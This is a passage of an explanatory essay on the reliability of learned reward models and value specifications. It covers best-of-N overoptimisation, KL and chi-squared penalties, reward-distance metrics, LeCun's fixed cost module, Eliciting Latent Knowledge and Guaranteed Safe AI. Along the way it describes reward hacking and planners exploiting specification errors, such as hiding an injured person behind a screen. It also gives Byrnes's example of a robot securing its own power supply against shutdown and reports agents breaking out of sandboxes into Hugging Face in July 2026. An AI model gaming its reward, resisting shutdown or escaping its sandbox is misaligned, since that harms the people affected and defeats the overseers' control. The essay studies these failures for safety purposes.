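Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible answers, of which 999 have a true reward of 1 and one has a true reward of 0. The reward model scores the 999 correctly but assigns the bad answer a score of 10. If a tester samples answers uniformly, the average error is 10 / 1,000 = 0.01. The model ranks 99.8% of all pairs correctly, and a tester who tries 100 random answers has about a 90% chance of finding no error. But a policy that maximises the score always chooses the bad answer, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

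### How far the policy moves from the test data

A test measures error on the answers the tester samples, and optimisation changes which answers appear. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much this matters for a single prompt. They start from a reference policy π_ref, which is the language model before anyone optimises it against the reward model. The model's error, ε², is its average squared error on answers drawn from π_ref. The coverage coefficient of another policy π is

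C(π) = the average of π(y) / π_ref(y) over answers y drawn from π

It equals 1 when π is the reference policy, and it grows as π favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then gives

average error under π ≤ √(C(π) × ε²)

In the example, ε² = 10² / 1,000 = 0.1. The policy that always gives the bad answer has C = 1 / 0.001 = 1,000, so the limit is √(1,000 × 0.1) = 10, which equals the model's error on that answer.

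Regret can arise when the reward model underrates the best policy or overrates the policy selected by maximising the learned reward. A low average error therefore guarantees low regret only if the reference policy covers both policies well. Maximisation often selects policies that the reference policy covers poorly. For example, if the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of one half, a policy that always gives that answer has a coverage coefficient of 2^100, or about 10^30. Keeping the bound on the reward model's average error under that policy below 0.1 would require ε to be below about 10^−16.

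Better algorithms cannot remove this dependence. Huang and colleagues prove that every method of choosing answers has cases in which it loses at least ¼√(C × ε²) compared with some policy whose coverage coefficient is at most C.

### More samples can make the answer worse

Best-of-N sampling, the simplest way to use a reward model, draws N answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. In the example, the chance of returning the bad answer is 1 − 0.999^N, which is about 1% for 10 samples, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

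More sampling can only hurt here, because nearly every answer is already as good as possible. It usually helps at first, because a larger sample is more likely to include an excellent answer. Huang and colleagues' bound on the regret of best-of-N has one term that shrinks roughly as C / N and another that grows as √(N × ε²). They also construct cases in which the regret grows at the second rate. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the scores of the selected answers stayed high.

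A developer may have no way to know where the turning point is, especially since it can differ between prompts. Even with the ideal N, best-of-N can have regret of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves order ε. Ignoring constants, these are 0.01 and 0.001 when ε = 0.001.

### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

Developers who train a policy on a reward model usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the reference policy. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's answers, multiplied by a coefficient β that the developer chooses.

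In the example, always giving the bad answer raises the average score by about 9. This policy's KL divergence is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, so with β = 1 the gain exceeds the penalty. The policy with the highest penalised score gives the bad answer 89% of the time.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors, and adds a chi-squared penalty, which equals ½(C − 1). Always giving the bad answer now incurs a penalty of 499.5 for the same gain of 9. With the chi-squared penalty alone and β = 1, the best policy gives the bad answer 1% of the time.

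The KL penalty would also work with a larger β, since β = 10 reduces the bad answer's share to about 0.25%. But that share depends heavily on the size of the error. If the reward model gave the bad answer 100 instead of 10, the share would rise to 95%, while under the chi-squared penalty with β = 1 it would rise from 1% to 10%. This is because the bad answer's odds grow exponentially with its score under the KL penalty, while its probability grows only in proportion to its score under the chi-squared penalty.

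With the chi-squared penalty, the guarantee also depends only on how well the test data cover the policy that the developer hopes to match. Without a suitable penalty, the guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that the optimiser might reach. In the 2025 paper, a sampling method based on this penalty achieves a regret of order √(C × ε²), which matches the lower bound apart from a constant. But the ideal β depends on C and ε, and developers usually know neither. If β is too large, the policy stays close to the reference policy and misses good answers.

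*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a worse failure of the KL penalty, which can occur when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. A policy can then raise its average score without limit by very occasionally giving an answer that the reward model vastly overrates, while its KL divergence stays close to zero and its true quality does not improve. Training may find a better policy instead, but the paper predicts the failure in many practical set-ups, such as those that hold the KL divergence fixed.

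Limiting the scores prevents this. In the example, capping every score at 2 would reduce the bad answer's share under the KL penalty with β = 1 from 89% to about 0.3%.

When an agent acts over many steps, a small change in its action probabilities can lead it to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore applies the chi-squared penalty to how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. It proves that optimising a faulty reward with this penalty can improve the true reward, and reports better true rewards in all its test environments.

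### What learned rewards pay attention to

Penalties limit the damage from errors but don't show where the errors are. Michaud and colleagues made an early attempt to find such errors by inspecting the reward function. Besides the grid task, they examined networks trained to predict rewards in the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. The networks learned from the games' true rewards rather than people's judgements, so the training data were unusually clean.

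The researchers blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. The ball's position mattered most in Breakout, where a player bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, while the score display mattered most in Seaquest. The Seaquest network could predict a reward by detecting a change in the display, without recognizing the digits. Breakout also displays a score, but it updates one step after the reward, so the network can't use that change to predict the reward.

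When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout network's outputs stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became much noisier. This suggests that a policy trained on the Seaquest network should suffer most. The researchers trained policies to find out, and measured them by the games' true rewards:

| Game | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward | Second as a share of first |
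|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Measured against the true reward, the Seaquest network did better without its main cue. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, so the improvement may be due to chance, but they show no sign of the expected collapse.

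Saliency maps (maps of what a network attends to) and counterfactuals (handmade inputs) were poor predictors of how well a reward would transfer to a changed environment, because both methods give all changes in output equal weight. Rescaling the rewards can change every output without changing any decisions, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the outputs only slightly and still send the agent to the wrong place. Michaud and colleagues suggest that better tools would need a measure of difference designed for reward functions, and they name EPIC as a starting point.

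### Distances between reward functions

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a two-stage method for comparing reward functions. It is designed to ignore differences that never affect the best policy, such as potential shaping and rescaling.

1. Convert each reward function R into a standard form: C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The capital letters are randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over them. Any potential shaping cancels out.
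2. Sample transitions and calculate the correlation ρ between the two standard forms. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), which is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for opposite ones.

In the opening example, EPIC gives the maximum distance of 1 because the true reward distinguishes only the bad answer from the rest, and the reward model reverses that distinction. But suppose instead that half of the 1,000 answers are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and the model's only mistake is to score one worthless answer at 2. The correlation is 0.992 and the distance is only 0.06, but a maximiser still always gives that answer. With a million answers and one such mistake, the distance falls to 0.002 and the loss is the same.

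Gleave and colleagues' theorem allows for this with a coverage factor K. No transition may be more than K times as likely under either reward function's best policy as it is in the test sample. The regret is then at most

16 × K × (size of the true rewards) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

For a task with 100 states and 4 actions, uniform sampling guarantees only that K is at most 100² × 4 = 40,000. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of size 1, the bound would allow a regret of 640,000 at a distance of 0.01, although an agent that earned 1 at every step would collect a discounted total of only 100. The bound is tighter if the sample resembles the two policies' behavior, but the tester rarely knows in advance whether it does.

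The researchers built a reward function called Mirage to show how the choice of sample can mislead. It is identical to the true reward in a maze task, except that it pays more near a "mirage" on the far side of a wall than at the real goal. They compared it with a good reward function learned by regression:

| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture | True return of trained policy |
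|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

When measured on random moves or on an expert's moves, Mirage is closer to the true reward than the good function is. On the expert's moves, its measured distance from the true reward is the same as the true reward's distance from itself. Only the mixture of random and expert moves gets around the wall and then strays far enough to reach the mirage.

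Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's bound compares the regret with the size of the rewards, when the useful comparison is with the gap between the best and worst policies. A loss can be small relative to the rewards and still be everything the agent had to lose. Their own distances also ignore differences between rewards for individual outcomes of an action if the average is the same. They prove a bound in each direction:

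- The regret from switching to any policy that the second reward function rates at least as highly is at most U × (best − worst) × distance.
- Some such switch causes a regret of at least L × (best − worst) × distance.

"Best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest true totals that any policy can reach, and U and L are positive constants for the environment. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. But U can be large. In the example with one mistake among a million answers, the distance is tiny but the loss is the whole gap between best and worst, so U must be in the hundreds.

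Skalse and colleagues also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. Distance correlated with regret at 0.778 for EPIC and at up to 0.873 for the STARC distances they highlight. In a larger task with a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimate was 0.90 for two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 for two opposite ones. The estimates could therefore still rank reward functions, but they were too inaccurate to give a useful bound on regret.

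These methods also require the true reward function or a good substitute, which developers lack when they learn a reward from people. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned reward functions with one another and trusting large groups that agree. That is risky for reward models built on the same language model, because they can inherit the same bias. The learned function must also give sensible scores across the whole sample of transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those they were trained on, and that their values for such transitions are inaccurate.

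### How well benchmarks predict trained policies

Developers of language models mostly evaluate reward models with benchmarks, which measure how often a reward model prefers the better answer. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well benchmark scores predict a reward model's usefulness. For most of their 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four.

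They first used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on maths, coding and other tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87. They then trained policies on 17 of the reward models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The benchmark helped identify poor reward models, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 all produced similarly good policies. The policy was much worse if the reward model came from a different line of language models than the policy, or was trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

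The coverage coefficient may explain part of this contrast. Best-of-16 sampling can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so its answers stay close to the reference policy's, but PPO has no such limit. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that during training, the reward model scores only the current policy's answers, which may differ substantially from those in a benchmark.

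Later papers report that older measures predict little and that their own predict much more:

- *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies on 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, and accuracy on the paper's own benchmark for more than 60%.
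- *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning. Plain accuracy had a correlation of 0.366 with the trained policies' performance. A score that also checks the logic of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.947.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims a significantly higher correlation than other benchmarks for both best-of-N and PPO.

In each case, the developers of a new measure chose the tasks on which it performed best. Plain accuracy also did poorly in *R-Align* partly because the chosen models all had accuracies between 73% and 76%, which leaves little variation to predict from. The evidence that benchmark accuracy is an unreliable guide to reinforcement learning is fairly strong, since several groups found this with different methods, but the evidence for any particular replacement is weaker.

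Even a perfect correlation would describe only average performance on ordinary tasks. If a reward model has a serious fault on one prompt in 10,000, a random set of 1,865 prompts has an 83% chance of missing it.

### What a worst-case guarantee would have to cover

A guarantee that holds however hard the policy optimises has to limit the reward model's *largest* error. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a regret bound for best-of-N that grows with this error. If no score differs from the true reward by more than δ, a maximiser choosing a single answer loses at most 2δ, by the same reasoning as in Brown and colleagues' two-environment test. No one can check the limit by testing every case, because it must hold for every prompt and every answer the system could produce, including answers nobody has written.

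The alternative is to combine a limit on average error with an enforced limit on the policy. Suppose the system never makes any answer more than 100 times as likely as the reference policy does, so the coverage coefficient is at most 100. If ε = 0.01, the average error on the policy's answers is at most √(100 × 0.0001) = 0.1. The true reward of the highest-scoring policy within the limit is then at most 0.2 below that of the best policy within it.

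The engineer would still have to establish ε, and a sample can miss a rare but enormous error, as in the opening example. This problem is manageable only if scores and true rewards have a fixed range. If both lie between 0 and 1, about 30,000 randomly sampled answers with no errors would give 95% confidence that ε is below 0.01. Someone would have to know the true reward of all 30,000 answers, and the result would cover only one prompt.

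## A fixed cost module that reads learned representations

A designer who distrusts learned rewards can write the objective by hand, fix it permanently and let the rest of the system learn. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an architecture of this kind. LeCun presents the design as a vision rather than a technical blueprint, and expects that making it work would take many years.

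### The parts and the planning loop

The value module in this architecture is the "cost module". It gives each state of the world a number that measures the agent's discomfort, and the agent acts to keep that number low. The main parts are:

- *Perception*, which turns sensor readings into a state s, a list of numbers that represents the relevant facts about the world.
- *The world model*, a learned network that predicts the next state from the present state and an action.
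- *The intrinsic cost*, the fixed part of the cost module, which scores a state's immediate discomfort.
- *The critic*, the learned part of the cost module, which predicts future intrinsic cost.
- *The actor*, which proposes actions.
- *The configurator*, which adjusts the other parts to suit the current task.

To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor then changes the sequence until it can't lower the total any further. The agent carries out the first action or the first few, observes the world again and makes a new plan.

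The cost of a state is a weighted sum:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ × ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ × TCⱼ(s)

The ICᵢ are the fixed terms and the TCⱼ are the critic's learned terms. LeCun suggests that a robot's fixed terms could include low energy reserves, excessive force on its body and the pain of nearby people.

The consequence engine has a similar design and also depends on its simulator. But its simulator returns outcomes that a programmer named, such as "human, hole", whereas LeCun's cost module reads numbers whose meaning comes from the network's training.

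### Why LeCun wants the cost fixed

LeCun argues that an objective is much simpler to design than a complete behaviour. It is also more robust, because an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change. He insists that neither learning nor outside interference should be able to alter the intrinsic cost, to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that the intrinsic cost could penalise violations of hard-coded constraints, so designers could include prohibitions as well as drives.

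A fixed cost is attractive for verification, because engineers would not have to check it again after each round of learning.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build such systems at his own company, AMI Labs. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that it has raised $1.03 billion and is developing world models that predict the results of actions and choose the best ones. The company promises that its systems will be "controllable and safe" in a statement included in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

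LeCun's latest remarks on safety are about system design in general. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the environments meant to isolate them, were badly designed (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He said in Seoul on 12 October that better architecture and safety engineering can control such risks, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

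If the agents were in fact doing what people asked, a fixed objective would have prevented the break-in only if it penalised leaving the sandbox and the agents could recognise that they were leaving it. Whether they could recognise this depends on what the module's inputs mean.

### From the camera to the cost

Suppose the designers want a term for "a person is hurt". A camera records an image x, and perception turns it into a state s = Enc(x). Real states would contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. The designers study many scenes and find that the first number is 1 when the lights are on and 0 when they are off. The second is 1 when somebody is hurt and 0 when nobody is. They therefore write

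IC(s) = 10 × s₂

An engineer can easily prove that this cost rises whenever s₂ rises and that s₁ has no effect on it. But she wanted to prove that the cost is high when a person is hurt, and the module has no input for that, only s₂. The designers observed the link between s₂ and injured people by studying the perception network on the scenes they happened to choose.

Retraining can break that link. LeCun's world model predicts states, not images, so its predictions can be equally good whichever number stands for which fact. Suppose that after retraining, perception returns the same two numbers in the opposite order and the world model has adapted to the new order:

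| Scene | State before | Cost before | State after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person hurt, lights off | (0, 1) | 10 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Nobody hurt, lights on | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) | 10 |

The fixed module now penalises light and ignores injuries, although its code is unchanged and the proof is still valid. The same can happen with any reversible change M to the states. If perception changes from Enc(x) to M × Enc(x), a world model that undoes M, makes its old prediction and applies M again will predict exactly as well as before. Real retraining would probably shift the states gradually instead of swapping two numbers, which would make the fault less obvious.

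Engineers could freeze the perception network along with the cost module. Perception would then stop improving, and the fixed part would include a large image network with no specification. A simpler precaution is to run a fixed set of labelled scenes through perception and the cost module after every retraining. Even the two scenes in the table would reveal the swap. Shifting codes are fairly easy to test for, provided people can label the scenes correctly.

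Some cost terms can avoid the problem by reading an instrument directly. A voltmeter on the battery measures the same thing before and after retraining. The planner still needs the learned world model to predict the future voltage, but the robot can soon check that prediction against the meter. A term for whether a person is hurt can't avoid the problem this way, because no instrument measures that.

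### When the categories themselves change

Retraining may also leave the new model with no number, or combination of numbers, that matches the one the cost module read before. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model of the world. His example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a model based on quantum physics, the new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, which would leave the goal undefined.

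He proposes translating each new state into the old states that behave most like it. He tested this on an agent that believes its corridor has four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

A program searched for a translation from five cells to four, and another from four to five, such that each model could replace the other when predicting movements and sensor readings. In the best of ten runs, the end cells of the five-cell model matched the end cells of the old four-cell model, the second and fourth cells matched the old second and third, and the middle cell was about half of each. The translated goal therefore gives the right end a value of 1 and every other cell 0, as most people would expect.

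The result would be less clear for a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second cell, the new second cell would be worth 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The ends are easy to translate because a sensor identifies them, but no sensor identifies a hurt person in this way. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for a large ontology.

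He also considers defining goals by sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this because designers care about the world, the readings are only a proxy for it, and an agent may manipulate them.

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth describes a difficulty that exists even before any retraining. He observes that people value things they infer, such as another person's happiness, and not the light that reaches their eyes. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. People also want the things themselves, not just the belief that they have them, so a smile that hides pain doesn't satisfy someone who wants others to be happy.

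But a latent variable belongs to a particular model of the world and may not match anything outside that model. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI system that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, while one that uses a better model will have no variable that corresponds to the ghosts. He thinks many variables do match something outside the model. Trees form a pattern that even an alien could recognise, because examining one tree gives information about others. Injured people probably form such a pattern too, but a designer would still need a way to find it among the numbers in a learned state.

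A commenter on the post doubts that any general method of matching variables would be enough. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have views about how to revise their values when that happens. In the commenter's view, the AI system should learn those views instead of applying a translation that somebody else chose.

### A reading that matches what people would believe

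Designers can find the right numbers by training a small network to read them. People watch videos and record whether anybody is hurt, and the network learns to predict their answers from the state. The designers then freeze this network and put it in the cost module.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how this can fail even if every label is correct. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look equally good. The prediction model must represent the tampering somehow to predict the video correctly, and the problem is to extract that information from the model.

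They add a "reporter", a network that answers questions using the prediction model's internal state. Its developers can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would fit those cases perfectly:

- A *direct translator* converts the model's information into human terms and reports what is true.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that.

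For the term "a person is hurt", the two reporters compare as follows:

| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody falls in full view (training) | Hurt | Hurt |
| Somebody walks past safely (training) | Not hurt | Not hurt |
| Somebody falls behind a screen (after deployment) | Hurt | Not hurt |

If the module contains a human simulator, the planner can lower its cost by putting up a screen. Labelling errors make a human simulator more likely, because it reproduces people's mistakes and the direct translator does not. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on installing sensors faster than an AI system can find ways around them.

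ARC, which published the report, later offered prizes for solutions. In its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC acknowledged that it does not know how to build a direct translator. One group of entries rewarded reporters for giving more varied answers, in the hope that they would have to use more of the model's information. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the model's internal state only as a source of random numbers for picking any story consistent with the video, so its answers would vary without being more truthful.

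These arguments concern what could happen in the worst case and don't establish which reporter ordinary training would produce. Researchers could investigate that by hiding some facts from the labellers and then checking the reporter against those facts, but this check is impossible when nobody knows the facts.

### Byrnes's critique

In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the most direct criticism of the cost module, Byrnes (2023) argues that several of LeCun's suggested drives would work against human control. For example, a robot that dislikes running out of power has a reason to secure its own supply in case people decide not to recharge it. Removing such drives would not be enough, because almost any goal gives an agent some reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

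LeCun also suggests drives for empathy and company but does not explain how to program them, so Steven Byrnes describes one possible method. People rate video frames from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are happy and whether anybody is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the designers then freeze the network inside the intrinsic cost module.

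He expects both the frozen network and the critic to fail when they encounter situations unlike their training data. The planner makes this worse by searching for whatever scores well. In his example, an AI system finds that watching films of happy people lowers its cost. It then starts making its own films and discovers that certain textures score far better on the frozen network than any real scene. Freezing the network prevents it from drifting but also leaves its errors uncorrected, so the planner can still find them.

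Byrnes relies on imagined cases, and he accepts that LeCun may have a different design in mind. For instance, Byrnes's frozen network reads video frames, whereas LeCun's intrinsic cost reads states. Reading states would not remove the errors, and it would add the problem that the learned code for those states can shift while the cost module stays fixed. Byrnes also accepts that a solution must exist in principle, since something in the human brain produces kindness.

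His claim that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost is well supported, because LeCun's paper offers only brief examples. His prediction that the resulting system would seek power is more speculative. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply named after LeCun's design for the world model, proposes changes that might solve the problems rather than defending the architecture LeCun published.

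### Three ways around the fixed terms

Even if every input means what the designers intended, the agent may not act on the fixed terms.

The terms are fixed, but the configurator can change their weights. Suppose a robot can wait six steps for somebody to move, at a cost of 1 per step, or push past them and hurt them for one step, at a cost of 10. With equal weights, waiting costs 6 and the robot waits. If the configurator doubles the weight on delay, waiting costs 12 and the robot pushes past. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments could make the basic drives, including any that serve as safety guardrails, hard to control. He suggests that simple weights may be more appropriate for the fixed terms, but the weight in this example is simple and still reverses the robot's decision.

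Engineers could prevent the reversal with fixed limits on the weights. The limits would have to account for plan length, because even with equal weights, waiting 11 steps adds more to the total cost than injuring somebody. If plans never exceed 20 steps, the weight on delay must stay below half the weight on injury. This is simple to prove for two terms, but the critic adds its own learned terms to the same sum, so its output would need a limit too.

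The critic can also mispredict the fixed cost. It learns from a memory of past states and the intrinsic costs that followed them. In the simplest version that LeCun describes, training reduces

(IC(state at time t + δ) − TC(state at time t))²

where δ is a fixed delay. If δ is 10 steps and somebody is hurt only at step 5, the cost at step 10 is zero and the critic learns that the first state was safe. LeCun mentions more complex versions that predict total future cost, which would fix this particular fault. Any version can still be wrong about states unlike those in its memory. The memory can also include states that the world model only imagined, so the critic may learn from the world model's mistakes.

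The third way around the fixed terms is to act without evaluating them. Planning is slow, so the agent also has a fast mode in which a learned policy maps the state directly to an action. LeCun states that this mode uses neither the world model nor the cost to choose. The policy learns to imitate the planner's choices, much as the ACAS Xu networks learned to imitate a table, and it can likewise be wrong in states that fall between its training examples. A proof about the cost module doesn't cover such errors.

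An engineer can test the policy by running the planner on the same states and counting disagreements. She could also have the agent check each fast action with the world model and the cost module before carrying it out. This check requires one prediction instead of a full search, though it protects only against harm that the prediction reveals.

### Plans that look cheap because the prediction is wrong

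The planner compares predicted costs, so it tends to choose plans whose costs the world model has underestimated. Suppose a familiar plan costs 5, which the world model predicts correctly, and 1,000 unfamiliar plans would each cost 8. The predictions for the unfamiliar plans are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of these predictions will typically be about 1.5, which is 6.5 below the true cost. The planner therefore chooses a plan that costs 8 over the familiar one that costs 5.

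LeCun's actor could find such errors efficiently. Every module is differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change in each action would alter the predicted cost, and adjust the actions to reduce it. Christian and colleagues used gradients in a similar way to find strange strings that reward models score highly.

Replanning gives some protection because the agent carries out only the start of a plan before it looks at the world again, so it can abandon a plan that isn't working. This doesn't help if the first action is harmful.

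Engineers can measure this problem by recording the predicted cost of each plan and comparing it with the cost the agent later observes. They should do this both for plans the planner chose and for plans picked at random. In the example, random unfamiliar plans would on average cost what the world model predicted, while the chosen ones would cost about 6.5 more than predicted. The same records would show how often the critic's forecasts were wrong in the situations the agent reached. Engineers would have to run dangerous plans in a simulator.

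The records can miss harm that the agent doesn't perceive, because the agent calculates the observed cost from its own perception. If a plan leaves an injured person behind a screen, the world model may correctly predict that the agent will perceive nobody as hurt. The predicted and observed costs then agree, so the error appears to be zero. A tester can look up who is hurt in a simulator, but after deployment somebody would have to check behind the screen.

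## Whether intended values can be written as a specification

Even if engineers could guarantee that one number in a robot's state always measured physical injury, they would still have to decide whether fear or humiliation also counts as harm, and how much risk of each kind people should accept. Those decisions belong in the specification and can't be derived by proof.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose writing such decisions in mathematics and proving that an AI system respects them.

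### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three parts produce the guarantee:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

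Without a world model, a specification for a home robot that carries hot soup past a child can restrict only the robot's outputs, such as its speed. A world model lets the specification also limit the risk of burns. Suppose the world model implies that at most 1 slow trip in 10,000 ends in a spill near a person, and that at most 1 such spill in 10 burns somebody. The risk of a burn is then at most 1 in 100,000 per slow trip. If the specification allows a risk of 1 in 50,000, the verifier can certify the slow trip.

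Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. Someone has to estimate ε without help from the proof, and the formula assumes that the specification is right.

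### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of specification in levels, by how much safety each would give if it worked. The examples in the last column apply these levels to the home robot.

| Level | Kind of specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The maker sells the robot unchecked |
| 1 | Human judges rely on intuition | People watch the robot and vote |
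| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets | "Don't hurt anyone" |
| 3 | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | The arm never pushes harder than 50 newtons |
| 4 | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | The daily risk of "hurt" stays below one in a million, and a network recognises "hurt" |
| 5 | Many parts that AI systems write and people audit | Separate definitions of injury, distress and consent |
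| 6 | Hand-written rules for broad properties that are hard to formalise | A full definition of harm |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | The intended values themselves |

Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write level 3 specifications, for instance to keep a drone inside a safe region. A level 7 specification would leave no specification gap, but nobody has written one.

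Specifications become hard to write well below level 7. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, so this specification needs a very detailed world model. The developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. Under either wording, people will disagree about whether some advice is harmful.

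A measurable stand-in for harm is easier to specify. Injury reports, for example, usually rise and fall with injuries. But a system that has to keep reports low can also succeed by discouraging people from reporting. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if a strong planner will optimize against it.

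They reduce the pressure somewhat by ruling out open-ended scores. A safety specification must be something a system can satisfy completely, such as "keep the risk of a burn below 1 in 50,000" rather than "make the home as safe as possible." Once a plan meets that limit, the planner has no reason to search for stranger plans that lower the risk further. A badly chosen definition of "burn" would still be wrong, but the planner would have less incentive to exploit it.

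### Proofs about the physical world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests software on randomly generated inputs, likes formal verification but thinks that many papers claim too much for it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and warns of a substantial gap between each of these and the next. In his view, guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem from showing that the AI system is safe to showing that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather developers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

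His example is Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal to require DNA synthesisers to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

Other critics point to the lack of precedents. A manufacturer could charge a great deal for a drone proven never to injure anyone, but none sells one. Engineers do use formal verification for spacecraft and cars, for example, but their proofs cover the software or a simplified model of its surroundings, not the actual landing or traffic. What is missing is mostly an accurate model of weather, bodies and other drivers. AI systems may soon make proofs much easier to find, but that would not supply such a model.

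Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which it could not do in a world too chaotic to model. The second reply is reasonable for world models but doesn't apply to specifications. A dangerous system needs accurate predictions of what people will do, but not an accurate definition of what is good for them, so its existence would not show that anyone can write such a definition.

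Even some engineers who work on formal methods for AI safety refuse to specify human values. They expect any formula for morality to contain errors that a strong optimiser would find and exploit. They prefer to verify ordinary software, where people can state exactly what they want in a formula.

### Narrow harms and competing definitions

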